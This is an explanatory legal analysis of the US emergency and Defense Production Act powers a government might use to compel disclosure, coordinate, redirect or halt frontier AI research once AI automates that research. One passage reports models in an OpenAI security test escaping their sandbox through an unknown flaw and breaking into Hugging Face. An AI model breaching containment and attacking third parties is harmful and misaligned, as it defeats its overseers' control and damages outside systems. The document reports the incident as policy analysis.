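# Emergency legal powers governments could use after a warning that AI is automating AI research

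## The warning, the measures it might call for, and what an emergency power is

Emergency powers are legal powers that let a government act faster or further than ordinary law allows, usually after a formal finding that some danger exists. Governments have used them in wars and epidemics, to freeze foreign assets, and to keep power stations running. In 2026 they became part of the debate over artificial intelligence, because companies building the most capable AI systems reported that those systems were starting to take over the work of building their successors. In the United States, what the government could lawfully order in response to such a report, and how soon, depends mostly on statutes that Congress wrote for other dangers.

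### What it means for AI to automate AI research

To build a better AI model, researchers pick an idea, write code to test it, run the experiment on specialised chips and use the results to decide what to try next. The ideas that work go into the next large training run. AI already does a good part of this. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that by June 2026 models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. In research automation, AI systems also choose the experiments and interpret the results, while people set goals and check the work now and then. Each improved model can then help to build the next, so the gains may compound, a process people in the field call recursive self-improvement. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) covered a public warning in June 2026 in which Anthropic cited its own data on faster coding,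 debugging and research as early signs of this process.

A research automation warning is an official or credible finding that AI systems now do most of the work of developing better AI systems. The closest so far came in November 2026 from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR studied Anthropic and found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up. ABC News reported the doubling to a general audience in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

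That finding still does not meet the definition. If the pace doubles and AI supplies just over half of the increase, AI could account for as little as about a quarter of current progress, and a share of progress is different from a share of the work. The range is also wide. Officials who wanted to act on a warning would probably have to rely on evidence of about this quality and defend it later in court.

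Much of the law on technology applies when something is sold, exported or released. This makes internal use legally difficult, because a developer can run its own model on its own research, in its own data centre, without doing any of these things. A bipartisan draft bill that members of the US House of Representatives published in June 2026 is typical. As Axios described it, the bill would require large developers to report critical safety incidents, and to write and carry out plans for dealing with risks before they release new models. The planning requirement is tied to release, which never happens if a model is kept for internal use.

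An AI model can cause harm outside the company that built it before it is released. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the system meant to isolate them, reached the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that about 700 AI agents took part and that OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to a research model it had never released. Because this was a security test with safeguards deliberately reduced, it is weak evidence about automated research. But it does show that a government cannot safely wait for a model's release before taking an interest.

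### A hypothetical case and five measures

Suppose an official evaluation finds that one American frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general AI models) has automated most of its research. The company has not released its newest model. It has data centres in the United States and two other countries, and its staff includes foreign nationals. It has broken no identifiable law, and it intends to continue automating its research.

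Several of the strongest American powers apply only to dealings with a foreign element, which foreign staff and overseas servers may supply. Such staff and servers also put part of the operation under other governments' jurisdiction. A company with only American staff and servers would be harder to reach through trade and sanctions law, but easier to reach through a court order enforced by marshals.

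After the warning, a government might want any of five measures:

1. Disclose. The company must tell officials what is happening: how much of the research its systems do, how fast the models are improving, what has gone wrong. Anthropic redacted part of METR's November report before the public saw it. A legal order could take that choice away from a company, at least as far as officials are concerned.
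2. Secure. The company must protect its model weights and its know-how from theft, and limit who can get at them. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone who holds them and enough compute, meaning chips and data centres, can run it.
3. Halt or slow. The company must stop the automated research or keep it under some maximum pace. Anthropic adopted a small voluntary version at the end of November 2026. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and the delay may grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).
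4. Redirect. The company must move compute from building stronger models to safety research, or to defence work that the government chooses.
5. Take over. The state itself runs a data centre, or the whole firm. The talks that Axios mentioned in June 2026, about AI companies voluntarily ceding shares to the federal government, concerned something much milder, since the companies would have to agree.

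These measures cannot simply be ranked from mild to severe, because they act on different things. A halt leaves the weights where they are, so an employee or a thief who copies them can resume the work elsewhere. Security alone does not stop the research. If American officials seize a data centre in Virginia, a copy of the model in another country keeps running until someone there switches it off.

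Disclosure is the least intrusive of the five measures, and the others depend heavily on it. Officials cannot draft a sensible halt order until they know which computing jobs count as research. This can be hard to tell, because a model fixing bugs in the company's billing software does similar work to one fixing bugs in its training code, perhaps on the same machines. Redirecting research is also hard to separate from halting it. Safety research involves running and sometimes training advanced models, so under an order to do more of it, many of the same chips would still be running somewhat similar jobs, and inspectors would need to distinguish the safety work from the research it was meant to replace.

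### Standing, emergency and standby powers

An agency can use a standing power at any time if it meets the conditions in the statute. One example is export licensing, which the US government used against Anthropic in June 2026. An emergency power requires something exceptional, usually a formal finding by the president or a minister, and lets the executive skip steps or exceed the normal limits. A standby statute is passed in advance but can be used only once a defined trigger is met. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would work this way.

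Emergency powers and standby statutes both lie unused most of the time, but they differ in who decides what triggers them. Under a broad emergency power, the executive judges at the time whether events amount to an emergency, whereas in a standby statute the legislature has already described the event and, normally, the permitted response. For the hypothetical developer, a standby statute would settle in advance whether fast research inside a private company is an emergency at all, which lawyers would otherwise argue about during the crisis.

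The drawback is that a legislature must pass the statute beforehand. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. If he is right about how slowly institutions move relative to AI, a legislature that starts drafting after the warning will finish too late, and the executive will use whatever laws already exist.

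### What a declaration of national emergency does

In the United States, declaring a national emergency does not by itself give the president any new power. *One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency" in Context and in Court* (Kranz, 2026) describes the procedure set out in the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The president issues a proclamation, sends it to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The president must also name the provisions of law under which officials will act. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, which presidents can do year after year.

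Congress can end an emergency sooner, but in practice it could rarely do so if the president objected. The original Act let the two houses end one by passing a resolution that the president did not have to sign. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress may not bypass the president in this way. The president can therefore veto a resolution to end an emergency, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. At a hearing in November 2025, Justice Neil Gorsuch called the result "a one-way ratchet" of power from Congress to the president.

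The Act does not define a national emergency, require particular findings or provide for review by judges. The real limits are in the other statutes that a declaration unlocks, many of which have their own conditions. Kranz, citing the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, puts the total number of statutes unlocked at 150.

If a president declared an emergency over automated AI research, the declaration alone would not give the developer any new legal duty. Officials would still need to find a provision that covers something the developer is doing, meet its conditions, and issue an order under it. The best-known candidate is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the president block dealings that involve a foreign element. An American company running its own model on its own servers in the United States may have no such dealings.

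Some emergency powers need no declaration. One is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which the Department of Energy used in May 2025 to order the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to keep running past its planned closure. The department cited in support the national energy emergency that President Trump had declared on his first day back in office that January, though a presidential declaration is neither necessary nor sufficient for using that section. Each order lasted about 90 days, but the department can issue them in succession, and two more kept the plant running into February 2026. The department justified the August order partly by forecasts of growth in AI data centres. The Campbell orders compelled a company to keep a machine running, whereas a government worried about automated AI research would more likely want to shut one down.

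American courts may also apply the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress before the executive uses a power of vast economic or political significance. They could then strike down an order halting research at a leading AI company if the order rested only on a broad phrase in an old statute.

### The dispute of September 2026

In September 2026, people began to argue publicly about whether existing powers would be enough. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. His second reason was the Hugging Face attack. He proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier company,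 coordinating safety standards and limits on the pace among companies in democratic countries, and then trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

The plan was more modest than some of the coverage suggested. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and Franzen pointed out that the one step Anthropic took on its own, letting in the evaluators, did not slow its work. Of the five measures, Amodei had committed his company to disclosure and asked for help with slowing.

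Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. He wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness, and that international coordination needed government help (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, also endorsed the plan (KSL, *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*).

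Trump replied in a post on Monday 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", adding, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" He did not say which powers he meant, and the White House did not immediately answer Axios's request for comment (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). Vice President JD Vance said the companies' pleas for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that Altman and Amodei could control the pace themselves without a regulatory framework. Sacks's point is fair, since nobody was forcing either man to speed up, but it is less persuasive about the industry as a whole, because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a rival.

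The claim about existing power is worth taking seriously, whatever one thinks of the claim about the president. The administration had already acted against Anthropic. Scribner mentions that the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk and that the administration had stalled the release of its Mythos model, and Boak also reports a temporary ban on one of its more advanced models. As the press described them, these steps concerned who could buy, receive or use a model, so they are little evidence of whether officials could order a company to stop research on its own premises.

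Trump became more specific within days. On 18 September, Phillips (2026) reported in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that Trump was relying on existing national security laws and on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Experts warned that nobody had tested such tools against frontier models, and the Act was due to expire in December.

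The White House then chose persuasion. On 29 September Trump met the heads of the large technology companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies signed a voluntary accord with internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, and the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

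In November, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law he outlined would include audits, embedded evaluators and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", but he repeated that he thought a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. He had already acknowledged in his September essay that some of the coordination between rival companies that would do most to slow the pace is legally difficult and would need the government's support. Declaring an emergency would not by itself remove that legal obstacle.

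## Orders to disclose and permission for rivals to coordinate

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is best known for letting the president put government orders ahead of a factory's other orders. Title VII contains two less coercive powers. Section 705 lets the president demand information from companies. Section 708 lets the government sponsor agreements between competitors that antitrust law might otherwise forbid, which is relevant to the legal obstacle Amodei raised in September.

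### What officials can demand under section 705

Section 705 applies to "any person", including companies. It allows the president to require reports, make a company keep records, inspect its books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. These powers don't depend on a sale, export or release, so they also cover AI that a company uses only internally. Officials could ask the hypothetical developer what share of its experiments AI agents had started without human approval, and send inspectors to the data centre to check the answer against the job logs.

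Officials must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The developer might argue that the government already has such data, since the warning in the hypothetical case came from an official evaluation. The government could answer that the research has moved on since then. The information must also be "necessary or appropriate" to enforcing or administering the DPA, and most of the legal argument has been about this requirement.

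If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the judge can punish further refusal as contempt. That procedure covers only testimony and documents, so if a company turned inspectors away, the government would probably do better to seek an injunction under section 706, which covers any violation of the Act. Wilful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. A House bill that the Congressional Research Service describes in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would raise the maximum fine to $100,000. A frontier developer would hardly notice either amount, but its executives would worry more about prison or contempt.

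A company can ask for confidential treatment of what it hands over. Officials then may not disclose the information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. Officials could therefore use section 705 to read the passages that Anthropic redacted from METR's report while the public version stayed redacted. Section 707 protects a company from damages claims for obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid, so a developer would have less reason to resist an order on behalf of its business partners.

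It is unclear how long the section 705 power will last. The Act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again, under stopgap legislation available from GovInfo, the government's publishing service. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists the provisions that survive expiry, which include section 708 but not section 705. Yet the opening words of section 705 grant the power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". Those words would have no effect if the section expired with the rest of the Act. Courts usually avoid reading a statute in a way that leaves some of its words without effect, which helps the government, but a company that wanted to delay could spend months litigating the point.

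### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden applied this power to AI in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to require ongoing reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most powerful general-purpose models. According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, by the legal research institute LawAI, the reports had to cover how companies trained the models and secured that training, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and how the models performed in red-teaming, where testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The order did not name a section of the DPA, but LawAI infers from its wording and from later Commerce Department statements that it relied on section 705.

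Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Companies also had to report the existence and location of any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second for AI training.

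The duty began with development, so a company could not avoid it by keeping a model in-house. But a compute threshold measures only the size of a training run. A developer could have answered everything in section 4.2 and still left officials with little idea of how much of its research the models were doing.

The Commerce Department began requiring reports by late January 2024, about three months after Biden signed the order. Boak noted in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (2024) that the companies had committed to certain categories of safety test but did not yet have to meet a common standard. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly and extended them to training runs planned for the following six months. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation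 did not change section 705, so a new order could restore the reporting duty.

### Whether a production law supports safety reports

No court ruled on the reporting duty while it lasted, but critics had a serious argument that it was unlawful. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that the DPA is for getting goods made, stockpiled or delivered first, and that a report on a model's safety does none of these things. Mehra adds that Biden justified the order partly by citing fraud, bias, disinformation and lost jobs, which have little to do with national defence. The National Taxpayers Union, in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, called the duty a backdoor licensing regime that would turn the executive branch into a gatekeeper for AI.

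The text of section 705 undermines much of the objection that the Defense Production Act concerns production and not restriction, because it does not limit the president to collecting information about production. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the president may collect information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence, and the Act defines national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Mehra accepts that Biden could plausibly have drawn the disclosure duty from this section. LawAI considers the objection "legally dubious". The objection would be stronger against an order to halt research, because a company can keep working while it answers questions.

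The National Taxpayers Union also doubted that AI had much to do with defence, citing a $5 million prize, then still on offer, for a model that could match a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This part of the objection is out of date, since models reached that standard in 2025 and Trump signed an order in June 2026 treating advanced AI as a national security matter.

Critics have a stronger argument from past practice. The Commerce Department has mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence, and LawAI found that its last survey of the AI sector dated from 1994. A survey announced in November 2026, which Newsroom America lists under the DPA, is more typical. In it, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department will ask about 500 manufacturers what holds back 3D printing in the defence industry. Even surveys like these have drawn complaints,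 including from President George H.W. Bush, who remarked in 1992 that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. A permanent duty to report goes further than any survey, and LawAI calls it unusual. Still, a government that lost in court over permanent reporting could send the same company a new questionnaire every month, each with its own stated purpose.

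After a research automation warning, officials would be wise to ask for less information than Biden did. Questions about the theft of model weights, or about whether a model can attack power grids, fit the Act's definition of national defence, but questions about bias do not. Officials could also tie the request to another DPA power. If they were considering allocating compute under Title I, they would need to know how the developer used its chips, so collecting that information would be part of administering the Act.

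### The voluntary testing order of June 2026

The Trump administration has so far preferred to ask AI developers for access to their models rather than require it. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners.

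The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment, and noted how much administrative structure it sets up for a voluntary process. Trump had been wary of going further. He cancelled a signing event planned for May because he disliked an earlier version, and told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to PBS News in *Trump signs executive order*. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes a statement in which the White House denied conducting oversight of AI models and called such oversight "government overreach". The Miami Herald reported that Altman said the order "gets the balance right".

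Under this order, a developer does not have to submit a model, wait for the result or fix what the testers find. Trump also specified that its testing provisions do not authorize compulsory licensing or preclearance. In the hypothetical case, the framework would help little even if the developer cooperated. The 30-day window comes before a planned release, and the developer has none planned. It could still volunteer its model for assessment during development, but the benchmarks measure cyber skills, and a model that runs most of a company's research could score modestly on those.

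Officials could still use section 705 under the order, because the order preserves agencies' existing powers and a compulsory report is not a licence. It is less clear whether section 705 would let them make the developer run new tests, since it mentions reports, records, inspections and testimony, but not experiments. Officials could certainly demand the results of tests the company had already done. They might also argue that a model is "property" open to inspection, and that the only way to inspect a model is to run it. That reading is plausible but new, and the developer would have good reason to fight it if inspection meant giving officials direct access to the weights.

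### How the government can sponsor an agreement among rivals

Disclosure would tell officials how fast the research was going. If several companies then wanted to slow down together, they would face antitrust law, which treats agreements between competitors to limit output with great suspicion. A government can lift much of that risk under section 708, whose procedure the U.S. Code sets out in detail:

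1. The president finds that current conditions could directly threaten national defence or the programmes that prepare for it. The president can delegate the work that follows to an official whom the Senate has confirmed.
2. That official consults the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, at least ten days before approaching the companies. The attorney general must approve the approach.
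3. The official needs published rules for making and running such agreements. If none exist, the official must propose them for public comment and publish the final version at least 30 days before it takes effect.
4. The companies negotiate at meetings that the official chairs and that the attorney general and the FTC chairman, or their delegates, attend. The government announces each meeting at least seven days ahead and keeps a verbatim transcript. It can close a meeting to the public if, for example, the subject is classified.
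5. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends it to Congress. The attorney general must find in writing that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose.

An approved agreement lasts five years and can be renewed. A participant sued or prosecuted under federal antitrust law or a similar state law can defend itself by proving in court that it was carrying out the agreement. The defence covers only conduct within the scope of an agreement that the government initiated, approved and actively supervised, and it fails if the other side shows that the company acted in order to break antitrust law. The accord that technology companies signed with the White House in September 2026 would therefore protect them only if officials had taken it through these steps.

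During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency made agreements with manufacturers and distributors of medical supplies so that they could share information, according to the Congressional Research Service. Trump delegated Defense Production Act powers for the pandemic to the departments concerned in March 2020, and the main agreement took effect that August. Five months is a long time if AI research is moving at twice its earlier pace. The process can be faster after an event that degrades or destroys critical infrastructure. If the president personally determines that an agreement is necessary, officials can skip the ten-day consultation and publish their notices as soon as practicable. A warning about automated research would not qualify by itself, though an AI-driven attack that brought down part of the power grid probably would.

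### Whether the agreement could be to slow down

LawAI thinks section 708 could cover agreements to pause, or to set a common pace for increases in the size of training runs. The wording is broad enough, because an agreement must "help provide for the national defense" and the president need only find that conditions *may* pose a threat. But the section's heading refers to preparedness and to "expansion of production capacity and supply", and the medical companies in 2020 were cooperating to get more supplies to hospitals. An opponent would say that an agreement by AI companies to do less is contrary to the section's purpose. Courts generally give a heading less weight than the text beneath it, so a well-documented slowdown agreement would probably survive a legal challenge, though nobody has tried such an agreement.

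The attorney general's finding would limit what the companies could agree to do. If shared security standards or outside evaluators in every laboratory would deal with the danger, the attorney general could not approve a cap on all the companies' training compute. A short common delay would be easier to justify. Rivals could, for example, adopt the 14-day wait that Anthropic has imposed on itself, with officials checking that they all complied.

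Section 708 gives officials another way to see internal work. Participants in an agreement must keep records of how they carry it out and promise in writing to let the supervising official, the attorney general and the FTC inspect those records. In an agreement about the pace of automated research, the records would have to describe research that companies normally keep private.

Participation is voluntary. The hypothetical developer intends to continue, and section 708 does not let the government force it to join. If it stayed out, it would pull ahead while its rivals slowed down, and they might well leave the agreement. Companies with business in Europe would also need to consider European competition law, to which the American defence does not apply. The companies cannot start the process themselves, so a president who believes that AI needs no guardrails could block it by declining to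 call the first meeting.

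## Orders to put the state first or to ration computing power

A developer that refused to join a voluntary agreement would still have to obey a lawful order under Title I of the Defense Production Act. Title I lets the president make companies do government work first. It also lets the president control how they use materials, services and facilities. Congress wrote it when officials worried about shortages of metals for the Korean War. Moving computing power between jobs is fairly close to that original use, but stopping research is much further.

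### Priority, compelled acceptance and allocation

The core of Title I is a single sentence in section 101 of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Priority in contracts and orders*. It lets the president require a company to perform a contract ahead of all its others if the president thinks this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Officials call such an order a rated order. If the Pentagon placed one for a commercial AI model, the company would have to handle the Pentagon's requests before those of other customers. The government regularly buys this way, including when it buys software and IT services (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*).

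The president can also require a company to accept the government's order, since priority would mean little if companies could refuse. This power covers only companies that the president finds "capable" of doing the work.

The last power in the sentence, allocation, lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he or she considers necessary or appropriate for national defence. The government can use it to control what a company does with its own plant, even if it buys nothing from the company. During the Korean War, officials used allocation to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. Congress added the word "services" in 1991, which makes it easier to argue that the power covers data-centre time. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whom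 Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents have barely used allocation since the Korean War.

Section 101(b) also requires the president to make two findings before the government can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence. The second is that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without disrupting civilian supply badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". A president can make these findings quickly. President Trump made them for ventilators and protective equipment five days after declaring the coronavirus emergency on 13 March 2020. President Biden's order on infant formula, which GovInfo reproduces, likewise let health officials control how the ingredients were distributed.

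A national scheme for rationing AI chips would need these findings. An order about one developer's data centre probably would not, because it would control how one company used equipment it already had.

### What a company can refuse

The Commerce Department's regulations implement section 101. Under FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*, a company must normally accept every rated order, regardless of its other work, and may not charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) lets an order placed for emergency preparedness set a short deadline for acceptance or rejection, subject to a minimum.

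A company may refuse a rated order for an item or service it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment. It may also refuse to supply something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. This last exception could well cover an unreleased model that a developer uses only for its own research.

A developer can refuse an order on these grounds unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, so the grounds offer much better protection against an over-eager procurement officer than against a determined administration. If the department overrode a refusal, the developer would have to argue that section 101 itself did not authorise the order.

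Wilfully defying a Title I order is a crime with the same maximum penalty as defying section 705. If a company obeys, section 707 protects it, so its customers could not win damages for delays that resulted from the order. This protection matters more under Title I because a rated order may force a developer to break its contracts with paying customers. The law firm Reed Smith (2020) describes the protection as limited. A developer would still be liable for failures unrelated to the order.

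### The threat against Anthropic

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei and threatened to use the Act if Anthropic did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. The Pentagon had agreed to a contract that barred the military from using Anthropic's model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. But in January, Hegseth had ordered the department to ensure within 180 days that all its AI contracts permitted "any lawful use".

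Rozenshtein argues that the legality of the threat depended on whether the Pentagon wanted an existing product on new terms or a new product. If it wanted the same Claude without the contractual restrictions, the government could say that the product was unchanged, since the model would have the same weights and capabilities, and that the allocation power lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the service it sold and that it did not offer Claude to anyone without them. Charlie Bullock, who has analysed how the Act applies to AI, thought neither argument "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

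An order to retrain Claude without its built-in safeguards would look much more like a demand for a new product. The government could point out that the Defense Production Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. It would also have a stronger legal position than the FBI had in 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in judges' procedural powers, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly authorises compulsion. But Rozenshtein doubts that courts would read the Act that broadly, and adds that forced retraining could raise unsettled free-speech questions.

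The underlying dispute is whether the president can make a company accept a contract for something it does not ordinarily supply. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have said the president can. Baker thinks that such a power "ought to be clearly stated in the law", and it is not. The agencies can point to the word "capable" in the law, since a company may be capable of making something it has never sold. Baker's reading fits the rest of the sentence better, because Congress gave the power to compel acceptance "for the purpose of assuring such priority". That sounds more like a way to stop companies from evading priority orders than a general power to force them into new lines of work.

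The dispute would matter after a warning that AI is automating AI research, because officials might want the developer to test its unreleased model for a tendency to sabotage experiments, or to build monitoring tools for its AI researchers. If the developer had never sold such work, it could argue that either order demanded a new service.

Bullock thinks that if Anthropic had received a formal order, it would most likely have complied under protest and asked a judge for a temporary restraining order, which courts can grant within days. But Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat changed the company's behaviour. The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the military needed Claude badly enough to force Anthropic to supply it.

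### The discussion about Nvidia's chief executive

In November 2026 the Act reportedly came up again as a means of pressure, this time over who should run the AI chipmaker Nvidia. The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and others had discussed using it as leverage with the board, which reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November. A Pentagon official denied the story, saying the conversations "never happened" (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*).

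An unnamed administration official told the Post that the Act could make Nvidia move more of its production to military projects, which would have reduced its potential profits. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* noted that the Act does not let a president make personnel changes at a private company. Section 101 also excludes "contracts of employment" from the priority power. On the official's account, then, the government could have threatened Nvidia with military orders to get the personnel change it wanted, but could not have ordered the change itself.

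After a warning, officials could likewise threaten to fill the developer's data centres with defence work unless it slowed its research. The threat might succeed, since months of disrupted business would be expensive. But if the developer promised to slow down and then didn't, officials would have no order to enforce. They would have to carry out the threat, and a judge who learned of their motive might doubt that the defence work was necessary.

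### Moving the developer's computing power

Of the five measures, Title I is best suited to the fourth, redirecting compute. For example, the government could place a rated order with the developer to search the software that runs power grids and hospitals for flaws before attackers find them. The order would have a strong legal basis because the Act counts this work as national defence. The developer already sells access to models that can do it.

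A rated order gives the government's work priority but lets the company choose which other work to delay or drop. The developer could make room by cutting off commercial customers while continuing its automated research, and section 707 would protect it from those customers' claims. An order for plain data-centre time might not solve this, because a developer that does not rent out servers could say that it does not perform that service. If the developer used servers rented from a cloud company, officials could send the rated order to that company instead.

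An allocation order gives officials more control. Under the Commerce Department's rules in the eCFR's *Allocation Actions*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, an order can take one of these forms:

- A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders that the government expects to place.
- A directive makes a company do something or refrain from it, which can include moving a facility from one purpose to another.
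- An allotment caps the quantity of a material, service or facility that may go to a specific use.

Officials could use a directive to require that the chips come from research. For example, they might order the developer to move 40 per cent of the chips then running automated experiments in its American data centres to infrastructure defence for 90 days. The order would not affect the commercial service.

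The Commerce Department would first have to write a plan that includes a determination that the defence programme is necessary or appropriate, the facilities affected, the share of capacity going to each purpose, and an assessment of the effect on the civilian market. The order must have start and end dates. Officials could draft most of this before any warning, provided they had already used section 705 to find out how the developer used its chips.

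Redirecting computing power to safety research would be harder. Officials could probably justify the purpose, at least for research on models that can attack critical infrastructure. But the developer's safety researchers might not want to work on the government's project, and Title I does not give officials the power to make them. A directive could therefore free thousands of chips for a programme with hardly any staff. Officials might then end up relying on the company's AI systems to do the safety research, which would raise the same questions about supervision that led them to act.

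According to Reed Smith, the Act also has no authority outside the United States, although the government can ask for help with priority orders in countries with which it has supply arrangements, including Britain and Australia. The developer could therefore move its research abroad on the day the order arrived, if it had spare capacity in its overseas data centres and no other law prevented the move.

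### Whether rationing can amount to a halt

Officials might be able to use allocation simply to stop the research. The government's best argument comes from the eCFR, where the Commerce Department says a directive can make a company "stop or reduce production of an item" or prohibit the use of selected facilities. Officials could therefore order the developer not to use its data centres for any experiment that an AI system had designed. Section 101 allows allocation on any conditions the president considers necessary or appropriate, and it does not require that anyone else receive the capacity a company gives up. The department issued most of these rules in 2014, and Congress has renewed the Act several times since without narrowing the power.

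The developer would answer that allocating something means sharing it out. When wartime officials stopped a factory from making one product, they wanted the metal for another. After a warning about research automation, the armed forces might have all the chips they needed, and officials would be worried about what the developer was doing with the rest. An order to leave those chips idle would use a supply law to prohibit research.

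The Commerce Department's rules support the developer here. They allow allocation orders only if rated orders cannot secure enough supply for national defence or if relying on them would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the normal economy. Officials must also spread the burden equitably among suppliers and may not make anyone give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. An order that singled out one developer when nothing was in short supply would have trouble meeting any of these requirements.

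The department could rewrite its rules, since section 101(a) does not require a shortage. Section 101(d) requires agencies to use the normal rule-making procedure, which usually involves public comment, though they can skip that step for good cause. Even with new rules, officials would have to persuade a court that "allocate" can mean "forbid". The major questions doctrine would count against them. Rozenshtein argues that a demand becomes harder to defend under that doctrine the further it strays from priority access to existing products, and a ban on research would be very far from that.

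The developer has the stronger argument, so a Title I order that only banned the research would probably fail in court. Officials would have a much better chance if they had a real defence need for the same chips. If a search for flaws in critical infrastructure could use most of the developer's research capacity, a directive to carry it out could displace the automated research until the search ended. A judge would probably want to know whether the government had paid for the work and whether the chips were actually being used for it. This approach might gain the government several weeks or months, but it would be expensive, and the developer could keep automating its research on any remaining capacity.

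Officials could also try to deny the developer new chips by capping the number that manufacturers and cloud companies may supply for automated research. If the cap applied across the market, the president would need to make the findings in section 101(b). The president might be able to show that AI chips are scarce and critical, but would also have to show that defence needs could not otherwise be met without serious disruption to civilian supply. The developer would keep the chips it already had, so research could continue to speed up under the cap if its models were finding ways to get more from each chip.

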